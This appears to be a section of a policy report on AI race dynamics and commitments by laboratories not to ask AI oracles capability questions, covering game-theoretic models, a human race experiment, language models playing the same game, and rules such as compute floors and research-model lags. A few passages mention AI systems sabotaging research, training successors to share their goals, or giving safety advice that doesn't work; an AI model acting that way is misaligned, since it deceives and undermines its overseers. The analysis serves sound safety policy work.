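Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with an effective hazard of 0.9, in which the leader is at the safety threshold and 0.1 ahead of its rival. If the rival always races, the leader gets 0.3448 by racing at once and 0.3396 by pacing until the rival catches up and then racing. Pacing gives the leader a short period of safety but loses its lead, so it races at once.

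If the rival will instead pace once it has caught up, the same slowdown is worth about 0.370 to the leader by their formula, which is better than racing. The technology and the danger are the same in both cases, but the leader's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do after catching up.

Even in the middle region, the firms don't pace from every starting position. In this example, a leader more than about 0.29 ahead does better by racing forever than by waiting for its rival, even if the rival would then pace. The firms also keep racing if the frontier is already far above the safety threshold, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean too much lost growth and too much exposure to danger. Laboratories that wait too long before agreeing not to ask an oracle how to build stronger AI may therefore go back to asking, even if they trust each other.

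### The threat to race forever

Firms can also base their choices on past events. The harshest rule of this kind is the grim trigger, under which both firms pace until one of them races, and then both race forever.

Fudenberg and Koh prove that, if the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, the grim trigger supports permanent pacing exactly when each firm values pacing at least as much as mutual racing at every point. A rival sees a breach at once and responds, so a firm that breaks the truce gets only the value of mutual racing. At a constant hazard of 0.9, breaking the truce lowers the firm's value from 0.400 to 0.345, but at 0.4 it raises that value from 0.400 to 0.417. A harsher threat wouldn't help, because no threat can push a firm below what it can guarantee itself by racing. The limit on the hazard keeps the threat believable, because a firm might not want to carry it out if racing were more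 dangerous.

The grim trigger is a poor rule for oracles, because a laboratory could set it off by accident by asking a safety question whose answer also speeds up training. Under a strict reading, the laboratories would then have to race forever. The pacing pattern is more forgiving, because a laboratory that slips slightly ahead waits for its rival to catch up, and then both pace again. In the middle region this pattern is already an equilibrium, so a designer doesn't need the threat of an endless race.

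Repetition can also support agreements that are worse for the public. For some values in the middle region, Fudenberg and Koh construct an equilibrium in which the firms take turns racing. Both earn more than they would by pacing, but they do so by taking the frontier above the safety threshold.

### Where a commitment device can help

When the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, the laboratories prefer a joint race to joint pacing, so making promises visible won't be enough. A commitment device has to change their payoffs, for instance through penalties. Above the upper cutoff, the device is less necessary because a leader gains by pacing for a while even if its rival keeps racing.

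In the middle region, the laboratories' expectations decide which equilibrium occurs, and a commitment device can change those expectations. Once each laboratory expects the other to pace, neither gains by leaving the arrangement. The device therefore has to make a promise believable, which is easier than compensating a laboratory for a permanent loss. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* is based on a simpler game with the same three regions. In its middle region, careful and reckless play are both equilibria, and the disaster risk from reckless play is between about 0.515 and 0.921.

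How believable a promise has to be depends partly on how much the firms trust each other. In an extension of *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh let each firm suspect that its rival is a type that never stops. If trust is low, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster. At intermediate trust, stopping immediately and racing forever are both equilibria. As trust becomes high, the chance that two rational firms race forever becomes very small.

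Faster detection has a mixed effect at intermediate levels of trust. A firm that expects to learn quickly that its rival has stopped may prefer to wait for that news before stopping itself, which can destroy the equilibrium in which both stop early. Even faster detection restores that equilibrium, so a modest improvement in monitoring could do harm that a larger one would not.

A designer can also try to move the cutoffs. In Fudenberg and Koh's model with the safety threshold, faster safety progress, greater patience and a higher hazard all favour pacing. A laboratory that refrains from capability questions can speed up safety progress by asking its oracle safety questions instead. With a constant hazard of 0.9, raising g from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the upper cutoff from 1.0 to 0.8, and racing is no longer an equilibrium. But both firms have the same threshold in this model, so the laboratories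 would presumably have to share their safety answers to benefit. And if the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, and rises slowly enough, racing remains an equilibrium even when safety progresses almost as fast as a firm can race.

### Several laboratories and one prize

The firms in these models earn profits continuously. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, instead models several laboratories competing for one commercial prize. The race runs from the first AI model that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Reaching that endpoint a year before a rival multiplies a laboratory's odds of winning the prize against that rival by 2.5. Each laboratory uses a constant share of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety and the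 rest for customers. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of all of them.

Three racing laboratories use 50% of their computing power for capability research, reach stronger AI in 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint value would cut that share to 0.06%, lengthen the period to 69 months and reduce the risk to 6%. If the rule could delay stronger AI by only 12 months, the risk would still be 47%.

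Most of the figures for the race are inputs. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted the strength of the contest until laboratories would choose to spend 50%. The figures for the common rule are results that depend on those inputs. If the racing risk is 25% instead of 75%, the rule reduces it to 3.8%, so the benefit shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21.

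Gan calls the pressure to race a hurdle: the amount by which one more month of delay must reduce the cumulative hazard before a laboratory will accept the delay. For N identical laboratories it is

hurdle = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how strongly an early arrival improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of everything the laboratories have at stake. For three laboratories the hurdle is about 8.3% a month, of which the contest for the prize accounts for 7.5 percentage points. Under a common rule it is only r, or 0.25%. The laboratories as a group keep the prize whoever wins it, and they count the whole danger instead of a third each.

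Adding laboratories increases the pressure. With two laboratories, the hurdle would be 5.0%, spending on capability research would be 11%, and the risk would be 53%. With four, the hurdle would be 10.6%, spending would reach the maximum of 95%, and the risk would be 81%. These figures assume that extra laboratories add danger only by changing how fast everyone goes. If each one also brings its own hazard, individual laboratories may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

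One laboratory restraining itself reduces risk far less than a common rule would. If it alone cuts its spending on capability research to 0.06%, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The overall risk falls to 57%, a reduction 27% as large as the one from a common rule.

Gan's laboratories hold back by using less computing power for research, rather than by refusing to ask an oracle questions. But his equations can still give a rough estimate of the effect of refusing, because in them better models speed up research, making it ten times as fast by the end of the period. If a laboratory keeps using 50% of its computing power for research but never uses a model better than the first one to help, it needs about 30 months instead of 18. If its two rivals don't slow down, its chance of winning the prize falls from a third to about 17%, so a laboratory that made such a promise alone would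 have a strong reason to break it.

Publication could remove the reason to race. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and Gan finds that they would slow to the pace that the common rule would set. A duty to publish every answer to a capability question might similarly slow laboratories with oracles. Gan warns that in practice laboratories publish after a delay and keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can read what they publish. The duty would also fail if a laboratory concealed its questions.

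The laboratories in Gan's model fix their research spending for the whole period, so they can't respond to each other's moves. His hurdles therefore measure how strong the temptation to race is, but a truce backed by the threat of retaliation might still survive that temptation.

### What secret questions change

Fudenberg and Koh derive their three regions by assuming that the two firms have identical profit functions, that a disaster would end both firms' profits, and that everyone can see the firms' capabilities. Some of these assumptions are doubtful even if nobody asks the oracle questions in secret.

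Restraint is harder to sustain among more than two firms if they compete for a prize as in Gan's model. Secrecy also makes it harder to know whom to punish. When there are only two firms, evidence that somebody else is asking capability questions points to the rival, but when there are five, the others have to find out which one is responsible.

Unequal profits make restraint harder to sustain, with or without secrecy. Fudenberg and Koh's result on the grim trigger allows for unequal profits, but it requires pacing to be at least as good as mutual racing for every firm. Suppose the hazard is a constant 0.6 and β is 1 for both laboratories, while α is 2 for one and 2.5 for the other. With g = 1/2, their lower cutoffs are 0.5 and 0.75, so only the first would pace. An agreement therefore has to satisfy the laboratory that gains most from progress.

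The assumption about disasters is reasonable for a loss of control over AI. It is less reasonable for an accident that ruins only the laboratory responsible, since a rival might profit from that. Secret questions don't change who suffers in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that firms care only about their own profits, and note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took wider social losses into account.

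Secret questions break the assumption that capabilities are visible. A laboratory can respond to a breach only when it learns of one, and that may not happen until its rival uses the answers. Fudenberg and Koh find in an extension that, at intermediate hazard, pacing fails if new capabilities stay hidden for too long. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which deals with agreements between countries, adds that deterring a secret advance takes more monitoring when there is less time to respond to it.

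Secret questions also undermine the model's assumption that capability grows gradually. The model caps each firm's speed at 1, but a laboratory could collect answers for months and then use them all at once. In the example with an effective hazard of 0.9, a laboratory that suddenly gained a lead of more than about 0.29 would do better by racing forever than by waiting. Its rival's threat to race would no longer deter it, so inspectors would have to find the questions before the laboratory used the answers.

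## Checking the theory against how people play

The models so far assume that each laboratory works out what every option is worth and takes the best one. But people run laboratories, and people often don't choose that way. There is little evidence on how they behave in an AI race. It consists mainly of one paid experiment, a repeat of it with language models as players, and tabletop exercises in which teams act out a race over several hours.

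### An AI race for small stakes

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, who model AI races mathematically, ran the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and matched them in pairs. Each person played a company in a race for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved their company forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. Each player then saw the other's choice, progress, earnings and risk.

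A race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so nobody could plan to defect in a known final round. The player with more steps won 100 points, and tied players split them. Players also earned more within each round by choosing Unsafe, getting 2.4 points instead of 1 against a Safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one.

At the end of the race, a player who won or tied could lose everything. The probability of this was the share of that player's moves that had been Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player who lost the race kept the points from each round, however many Unsafe moves they had made.

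For oracles, we can read Unsafe as asking capability questions and Safe as not asking them. If each player chose one option and never switched, the expected payoffs in points would be as follows.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Lone Unsafe | Lone Safe | Both Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

At 10%, a player earns more by choosing Unsafe whatever the rival does, and two Unsafe players earn slightly more than two Safe ones. At 60% and 90%, the game is a stag hunt.

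But players could change their choice every round, which makes mutual restraint more fragile than the table suggests. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the maximum risk is 90% and the rival always plays Safe. A single Unsafe move then wins the whole prize at a 10% risk, and raises the expected payoff from 59 points to about 99. An oracle owner who needs only one good answer to get ahead faces a similar temptation.

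### The planned tests

Before collecting data, Domingos and Han publicly registered their main predictions. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and expected a person's general attitude to risk to influence their choices.

The data supported neither prediction. Players in both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time. The figures are consistent with a true difference of a few percentage points, but not with a large one. Before the race, the researchers measured each player's attitude to risk by having them choose one of six gambles. These attitudes didn't predict Unsafe choices either.

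Domingos and Han added the 10% group after seeing that people weren't behaving as their original model predicted. Players in that group chose Unsafe 64% of the time, significantly more often than players in either of the other groups. However, 69% of them were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group, so the groups differed in more than the risk they faced. In regressions that control for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the difference is no longer significant.

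The null result fits the simplest theory fairly well, since the 60% and 90% games are both stag hunts. It fits badly with a richer version, in which Domingos and Han modelled a population where some players copy their rival's last move. With standard settings, that model predicts almost constant Unsafe play at 60% and almost none at 90%. To match the data, Domingos and Han had to add so much randomness that payoffs hardly influenced which strategies spread, so the match is weak evidence for any particular explanation of what people did.

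If laboratories are anything like these players, convincing them that asking is more dangerous than they thought may do little to restrain them.

### Copying, falling behind and first moves

Domingos and Han then looked for what did predict people's choices, using 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round onwards. These findings are exploratory because the researchers developed the analyses after seeing the null results. Some of the patterns may be due to chance, and only a new experiment could confirm them.

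The strongest predictor of a player's move was the opponent's last move. Its coefficient is about 0.6 in the fullest regression. This means that a player who has just played Safe, and who would choose Unsafe 50% of the time after the opponent played Safe, would choose it about 65% of the time after the opponent played Unsafe. In the type of regression that Domingos and Han had registered in advance, the coefficient falls to 0.28 and narrowly misses significance (p = 0.057). That regression gives each pair of players its own baseline, so some of the apparent copying may reflect some pairs being more reckless than others throughout.

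The effect in the paper's title is less well supported. When both players had just played Safe, each extra step that a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe move by about a third (p = 0.048). After a player's own Unsafe move, being ahead went with slightly more Unsafe play instead. The simpler regressions, which average over these situations, show no clear tendency for players who were behind to take more risks. These results are hard to interpret partly because players get ahead by playing Unsafe, so the leaders include many people who were inclined to play Unsafe anyway.

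Still, the situation where both players have just played Safe matters most for a commitment, because both play Safe while a truce is working. The result suggests that the player who is behind is more likely to end the truce.

People who opened with Unsafe were also more likely to choose it later, but the association is only marginally significant in the fullest regression. The first move may have influenced later ones, or it may only reflect the kind of player who made it. The fullest regression also leaves most of the variation in people's choices unexplained, scoring 0.04 on a measure of fit where 0.2 would already be excellent.

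### Language models as players

If language models played the race as people do, researchers could test commitments cheaply on thousands of simulated laboratories. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the same two-player game against copies of themselves. Domingos and Han are co-authors, so the study isn't an independent check on their work.

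The models played differently from one another. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%, while the three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. Humans chose it 56% of the time. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but about half of its games fitted none of the eleven common patterns of play the researchers identified, all of which appeared in the human games.

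The opponent's last move was the best predictor of what people and Claude Sonnet 5 did next, but it barely helped predict GPT-5-nano's moves, which depended more on its position in the race. Claude Opus 5's choices depended on risk much more than people's did: it chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players, using the two OpenAI models. Unsafe play didn't rise steadily with the number of players, although race models generally predict that extra competitors add pressure. The test was small, and adding players changed the payoffs, so the result is only weak evidence against the race models.

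A model can also make a sensible-looking move without following the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that wasn't one of the seven. It correctly answered 97.4% of questions about the rules, but only 22.2% of questions about how a move would change the state of the race and 16.7% of those that required calculating an expected payoff. The seven larger models may well do better, but we can't tell from their moves alone.

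Describing the company's executive as bold instead of cautious in the prompt raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured attitudes to risk made no detectable difference to how they played, so the instruction is a poor stand-in for a human trait. A researcher could therefore make a simulated laboratory keep or break almost any promise by changing how the prompt describes the laboratory.

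The simulations are therefore weak evidence about what companies and governments would do. They may be slightly better evidence about AI systems that do research themselves and choose which problems to work on, but choosing between two labelled moves in a game is very different from doing that.

### Tabletop exercises

Tabletop exercises are much less controlled than the experiment, but they let players negotiate, bluff and hide what they are doing. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes one such exercise, Intelligence Rising, in which four teams typically play governments and AI companies, for example the United States, China, OpenAI and DeepSeek. A game takes four to five hours, and Ross Gruetzemacher, one of its creators, told Axios that attempts to make it much shorter don't work. He and his colleagues also built an online version but consider the board game more instructive,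 which is a small reason to be cautious about relying on a 20-minute online task.

Players in these games can cheat in secret, which nobody could do in the experiment. In one game with five players, the person playing China, who had played before, began putting large resources into secret moves early on. This suggests that a designer should expect experienced players to look for hidden moves as soon as the rules allow them, though it can't tell us how often a real government would put large resources into secret moves.

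Three senior facilitators have drawn lessons from 43 games of Intelligence Rising, but they were interpreting a game they ran themselves. Its rules also help determine which strategies succeed, so if teams repeatedly race or repeatedly sign agreements, the rules may be the reason.

In one exercise based on the AI Futures Project's game, the players assumed a United States government that was unusually competent and worried about AI, and that led an international agreement to pause. The humans won easily. In another, they gave those qualities to China, which had much less leverage, and the AIs won easily. This suggests that an agreement may depend on who leads it. But the evidence comes from one session of each version, and the players had decided in advance which government would want a pause.

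Other exercises involve people closer to real decisions but leave out the race. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, where 15 to 20 senior officials at a time played cabinet members in an AI crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario in which players act as a committee of the US National Security Council. In both cases the players form a single government, so the exercises can show how officials reason under pressure but not whether a promise would hold when a rival is tempted to break it.

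### Designing for players like these

The experiment offers some support for making the first act of restraint visible. If laboratories copy each other, they should stop asking capability questions on the same day and let each other confirm it, instead of each waiting for the other to go first. But every player could see every move, so Domingos and Han couldn't compare visible restraint with hidden restraint.

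When laboratories can see each other's breaches, one breach can also lead to more. Suppose two laboratories each copy the other's last move, and one asks a capability question by mistake. The other asks one in response, then the first does the same, and they continue taking turns indefinitely. A commitment therefore needs a way for a laboratory to report a mistake before its rival responds, separate from any penalty for deliberate breaches.

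The value of a first move also depends on why it predicts later ones. If it predicts them only because it shows what kind of actor made it, a lab's voluntary restraint gives its rival useful information, but legally required restraint shows much less about what the lab would do if enforcement failed.

The weak evidence on falling behind suggests paying most attention to the laboratory that is behind. Inspectors could check it more often, and the leader could offer to share future profits or safety research with it, so that it has less reason to ask its oracle how to catch up. Correcting a laboratory that wrongly believes it is behind, as the United States believed during the missile race, would also help. But confirming that a laboratory really is behind could make it more tempted to ask.

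Unlike firms and states, these players were strangers who couldn't talk to each other or sign anything, and they received £2 plus a bonus of at most £5. Firms and states have staff to work out the payoffs, so they may follow the theory more closely than individuals in a short online game. But they also answer to investors or voters, who may punish them more severely for falling behind than players were punished in the game.

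The most serious difference is that one player's Unsafe moves in the experiment could never destroy the other's earnings, whereas an AI catastrophe could ruin both laboratories. We therefore can't infer from the copying in the experiment how people respond when a rival's recklessness endangers them too. In theory, the shared danger could make them either more careful or less.

A follow-up experiment could test this by letting either player's Unsafe moves wipe out both players' earnings. It could also hide players' moves from each other in some pairs, to find out whether seeing a rival refrain helps.

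## Deciding which questions to forbid

A commitment not to ask capability questions needs a rule that a researcher can apply before asking and a checker can apply afterwards. The definition of a capability question is hard to use as that rule, because it depends on what an answer would help people do, and the researcher doesn't have the answer yet.

A laboratory could instead draw the line by topic, the asker's purpose, the predicted effect of the answer, the computing power it uses for capability research, or which model may answer. Three questions raised earlier show how much these criteria differ: how to halve the computing power needed for training, whether a bridge will survive a once-in-a-century flood, and how to build a better interpretability method.

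### Lines drawn around the question

A rule about topics is the easiest to apply, since a checker needs only the text of the question. But it is hard to predict from a question's topic what its answer will do. A ban on all AI research forbids asking how to catch a model that deceives its users, as well as beginners' questions that any textbook answers. A narrower ban on training methods allows the question about deception, even though the answer may speed up training. Both bans miss questions in other fields whose answers would help build stronger AI. For example, a faster way to multiply large matrices is a result in mathematics, but it would also make training cheaper.

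A rule about purpose forbids questions asked in order to build stronger AI. A checker can't see intentions and has to infer them from project plans, budgets and the asker's job. A strict version would forbid even the bridge question if the asker wanted the bridge to carry chips to a new data centre. More seriously, the rule allows the interpretability question whenever the asker sincerely wants the answer for safety, and an insincere asker can claim the same. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* predicts that regulators will find it very difficult to tell safety research from capability research. Companies know far more about their own work than regulators do, and most research is probably a mixture of safety and capability work.

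A rule that forbids questions based on the expected effect of their answers comes closest to serving the commitment's purpose, but it requires a unit for measuring that effect and a forecast of it. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* offers a possible unit, which is how fast the computing power a laboratory needs for training falls. If that requirement used to halve every 12 months and an AI system makes it halve every four, the pace of software progress has tripled, which Forethought treats as a danger threshold. The training question asks for one such halving, so its answer would be equal to a year of that laboratory's ordinary progress.

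Somebody has to make the forecast before the answer exists, and the people best able to do so work for the laboratory. The threshold is also hard to set. A very low one forbids most safety questions about AI, while a high one allows small answers to add up. For example, fourteen answers that each cut training needs by 5% together cut them by about half. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, proposes setting thresholds for kinds of automated AI research instead, and encouraging companies to move resources out of any activity that exceeds its threshold. This handles small answers better, but somebody must still predict which activities are dangerous.

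### Lines drawn around computing power and models

Regulators already set thresholds based on computing power. As *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) explains, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. This threshold applies to the training of a single model, whereas a cap on capability research would apply to all the computing power a laboratory uses for experiments, training runs and AI research assistants.

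A cap on computing power blocks no questions, because asking one uses almost none. It only limits how fast the laboratory can test and use the answers. The answer to the training question would weaken even that limit, because it would double what the remaining computing power can do. The cap could also wrongly stop a large safety experiment if the checker counted it as capability research.

The checker must know what each computing job is for, and a company's financial accounts don't show this. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports, based on Anthropic's stock-market filing, that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of the company's spending on computing power in the first half of 2026. The rest includes free users and other internal work as well as research. A laboratory could also get around a cap by having an outside company generate training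 data and send it back. The AI Futures Project would therefore make companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data.

A rule can restrict which model answers instead of what people ask. One such rule, a research-model lag, lets capability research use only a model that is a fixed number of months old. A checker has to see which model received a request and decide whether the request was part of AI research. The rule wrongly blocks safety researchers from using the newest oracle unless it exempts them, and it allows any capability question that an older oracle can answer.

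| Line drawn by | Halve the computing power for training | Will the bridge survive? | Better interpretability method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden if the ban covers all AI research |
| Purpose | Forbidden if the aim is stronger AI | Allowed, with rare exceptions | Allowed if the aim is safety |
| Expected effect | Forbidden | Allowed | Depends on the forecast and the threshold |
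| Computing power | Allowed, but the cap slows use of the answer | Allowed | Allowed, but the cap may slow use of the answer |
| Model | Older oracle only | Newest oracle | Older oracle only, unless safety work is exempt |

### Mixed questions and split questions

Questions that serve both safety and capabilities, like the one about interpretability, are a problem wherever the commitment draws the line. If it forbids them all, safety researchers lose the oracle's help on the subjects where they need it most. If it allows them, some answers will advance capabilities even when everyone is honest.

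A determined asker can also split a forbidden question into several permitted ones and combine the answers. Rules about topic and expected effect are especially vulnerable because each part may look harmless, so a checker has to review whole projects over time. A cap on computing power still limits what the laboratory can do with the combined answer. A research-model lag is also fairly robust, because splitting a question defeats it only if none of the parts looks like AI research.

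### Pacing rules and what they require an inspector to see

Caps and lags come from proposals for pacing AI development. The AI Futures Project published its proposal in August 2026, after about a week's work, and calls it tentative. It has four options:

- a temporary pause on improving models, for example by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers;
- minimum shares of computing power, such as 70% for customers and 25% for safety research that companies publish;
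- a lag of perhaps nine months on the models that companies use for AI research;
- a limit on risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, with outside assessors estimating the risk.

It suggests starting with the pause, which needs the least preparation, then adopting either the minimum shares or the lag, and finally moving to the risk limit.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, turns these options into six rules and lists what an inspector would have to observe to enforce each. The last column below shows how many percentage points each rule takes off the risk of catastrophe, in a scenario where that risk is 75% at full speed. Gan sets each rule so that it delays progress by up to a year, except the safety floor, which causes no delay.

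| Rule | What it requires | What an inspector must observe | Fall in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause, all for customers | No capability or safety research | That no computing power trains or improves models | 12.3 |
| Pause with safety research | Capability research stops and safety research gets its computing power | That capability research has stopped and safety computing power does safety research | 54.8 |
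| Compute floors | Minimum shares for customers and safety research | How the laboratory classifies computing power, and its published safety research | 58.6 |
| Safety floor | More safety research at customers' expense | The same as for compute floors | 29.1 |
| Research-model lag | Capability research uses an older model | Which model capability research uses | 6.8 |
| Risk ceiling | The monthly hazard stays below a limit | The hazard itself, as outside assessors estimate it | 10.5 |

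The most effective rules move computing power into safety research early. Compute floors and the pause with safety research reduce the risk by at least 15 points in all ten versions of safety research that Gan tries. The risk ceiling's effect ranges from a 74-point fall in risk to a 24-point rise, because weak safety research makes the laboratory spend much longer near the limit.

Most of these rules restrict using an oracle's answers more than asking for them. During a pause, for instance, a laboratory could still collect answers to use afterwards. The research-model lag, however, directly restricts which oracle a laboratory may ask.

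### The research-model lag

With a nine-month lag, the owner may ask any capability question of an oracle that finished training at least nine months ago. The newest oracle can still help with bridges, medicine and everything else outside AI research. The rule is attractive mainly because nobody has to estimate how much a particular answer would help build stronger AI.

Auditors must still judge whether a model is conducting or assisting AI research, which the AI Futures Project thinks they could learn to do with practice. That seems easier than separating safety research from capability research, which they would also have to do if safety research were exempt. The AI Futures Project would like to exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to cheat.

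Gan's model gives a rough idea of how much a lag slows research. As in his model of the race for a prize, better AI makes research ten times as fast by the end of the period. If capability, F, runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, an older model multiplies research speed by

10^(F of the older model − F of the newest model)

Models improve slowly at the start of the scenario, so a nine-month lag reduces research speed by only about 17%. If the lag took effect at the end of an 18-month run at full speed, it would reduce it by about 85%. A lag that applied from the start would have a smaller effect by then, because it would already have slowed progress. By the same formula, Anthropic's planned 14-day wait would reduce research speed by about 1% at the start and 27% at the end.

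The AI Futures Project likes that the lag has a larger effect if AI speeds up its own development. People who doubt this will happen should expect the rule to have little effect, so they have less reason to oppose it. Companies would also probably release models to the public before using them for their own research, which would give society time to react. And the lag delays the point at which an AI could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals, which matters to an owner who isn't sure the newest oracle is truthful.

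Gan's estimates are less encouraging. The lag has to be 21 months to cause a year's delay, compared with nine in the original example. That delay reduces the risk only from 75% to about 68%. Across the ten versions of safety research, the lag's effect ranges from a 36-point fall in risk to a 12-point rise. If safety research achieves nothing, the lag raises the risk by 16.8 points.

The lag does poorly partly because it leaves only 5% of computing power for safety research, so the laboratory does little of that research in the time it gains. Much of the extra time also comes late, when every month of running the current model is dangerous. The AI Futures Project, however, wants more of the delay to come late, when more capable AI systems could help with safety work. Gan's results partly support this, since the lag reduces the risk by 18.9 points instead of 6.8 if safety research becomes three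 times as productive by the end. A lag would probably work better with a minimum share of computing power for safety research, a combination the AI Futures Project suggests but Gan doesn't test.

A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's post objects that it is hard to say when a model's training ends. Companies can indeed keep training a model after releasing it. The rule could count a model's age from its latest round of training, which would also stop a laboratory from training an old model on the newest one's answers and still treating it as old. The same reader worries that capabilities would build up without real-world feedback on alignment, meaning whether models pursue the goals their makers intend. But companies could still release new models for other uses and learn from those.

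### Exempting safety questions

The two pauses in Gan's table show why exempting safety questions might be worthwhile. Both last 12 months, but the risk falls by 12.3 points if customers get all the computing power and by 54.8 points if safety research gets what capability research was using. The first pause is roughly like an owner asking the oracle nothing about AI, and the second is like an owner continuing to ask safety questions.

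Gan's strongest result comes from a policy of doing safety research first. For a year, the laboratory uses all its computing power for safety research and does not advance capability. It then goes through the same 18 months of development as it would have at full speed. Computing power has quadrupled by then, so capability research needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and safety research gets the rest. This policy leaves a catastrophe risk of 8%, compared with 75% at full speed.

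The risk falls this far because safety knowledge protects every later model. In the model,

hazard = (danger of running the current model + danger of advancing to a stronger one) × e^(−S)

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. Each increase of 0.69 in S halves the hazard. The first year adds 1.96 and the next 18 months add 2.78, so by the end the hazard is about 114 times lower than it would be without any safety knowledge.

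The AI Futures Project offered its 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover only as an example. Gan mentions lower figures, including a forecasting group's 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 and medians of 5 to 10% in surveys of AI researchers. Both the 75% and the 8% are also based on the assumption that the danger ends when the 18 months of development are complete.

The 8% risk depends on how productive safety research is. Gan takes another of the AI Futures Project's example figures, a fall in risk from 75% to 40% under a limit on risk, and treats it as the effect of a 12-month pause. This implies that a month of safety research at its usual 5% share of computing power removes 8.3% of all later hazard. The learn-first policy leaves a 2% risk if safety research is that productive, and 8% if it is 69% as productive. The policy also requires the laboratory to follow the rule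 and serve no customers for 30 months, giving up 13% of the value of five years of services.

Early lessons must also remain useful for stronger models. If half of the knowledge doesn't carry over, the policy can keep the hazard below its ceiling only when safety research is slightly more productive than Gan's starting estimate.

The most serious objection is that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the chance of a catastrophe, as Gan himself points out. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as estimated, no rule can meet both the scenario's limit on monthly hazard and its one-year limit on delay. If it does nothing, compute floors raise the risk by 5.4 points, because the laboratory spends longer with each dangerous model. An oracle might make safety research far more productive, but an untrustworthy one could also give safety advice that doesn't work. The 8%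 therefore shows what an exemption might achieve only if the forecasters' guesses are about right.

The exemption can still be worthwhile if safety work also advances capability. When Gan assumes that a fifth of safety computing power does so, the pause with safety research still reduces the risk by 48.7 points. But it is important to know how large these capability gains are. In Gan's paper on allocating computing power, a regulator who must fix a rule in advance can leave the risk 5.9 points higher than necessary. Learning whether safety work also advances capability would remove that loss in one of his main cases, while learning whether safety research is weak wouldn't reduce it.

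The AI Futures Project proposes making companies publish the code and results of exempt safety research, which avoids having to judge each piece of it. A company that hid capability research there would fund it alone but share the benefit with its competitors. For an oracle, the equivalent would be to publish the answers to exempt questions. Publication reduces the temptation to cheat, but any capability gains then speed up everyone. Companies may also keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less relevant. The AI Futures Project would therefore allow some redactions and start by giving exempt research about 5% of computing power, little enough to tolerate even if all of it went to capability research. The share would rise to about 25% only once the arrangement seemed to produce safety progress without too much capability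 progress.

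## Binding one's own organisation by rule

A laboratory can ban certain questions in its own rules without anyone's permission, but it can often repeal the ban just as easily. A rule that its author can freely repeal is only a statement of intent, so the strength of an internal rule depends largely on how difficult or damaging it would be to repeal.

### Who can undo the rule

| Device | Who can undo it | What undoing it takes |
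|---|---|---|
| Executive policy | The executives who wrote it | A new version |
| Board-approved policy | The board | A vote |
| Legal charter of the company | Usually the board and the shareholders together | A vote by owners who may profit from racing |
| Contract with an outsider | The company and the outsider together | The outsider's consent, or paying damages |
| Law | The legislature | A new law |

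In the prisoner's dilemma worked out earlier, a laboratory gains 0.09 by asking capability questions, whatever its rival does, on a scale where winning safely is worth 2. A rule removes the temptation only if breaking or repealing it loses the laboratory more than 0.09. If outsiders would notice only one breach in four, the penalty for a noticed breach has to exceed 0.36, or 18% of the value of a safe win.

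Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, belongs in the second row of the table. The chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that has no veto over the policy. The company has issued nine versions since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Most of the changes were small, but Anthropic (2026) reports that it once finished a round of safety tests three days after its three-month deadline, and that the next version extended the interval to six months. The company's reason, that rushing makes the tests worse, is plausible, but a rival would still notice that the company extended the deadline after missing it.

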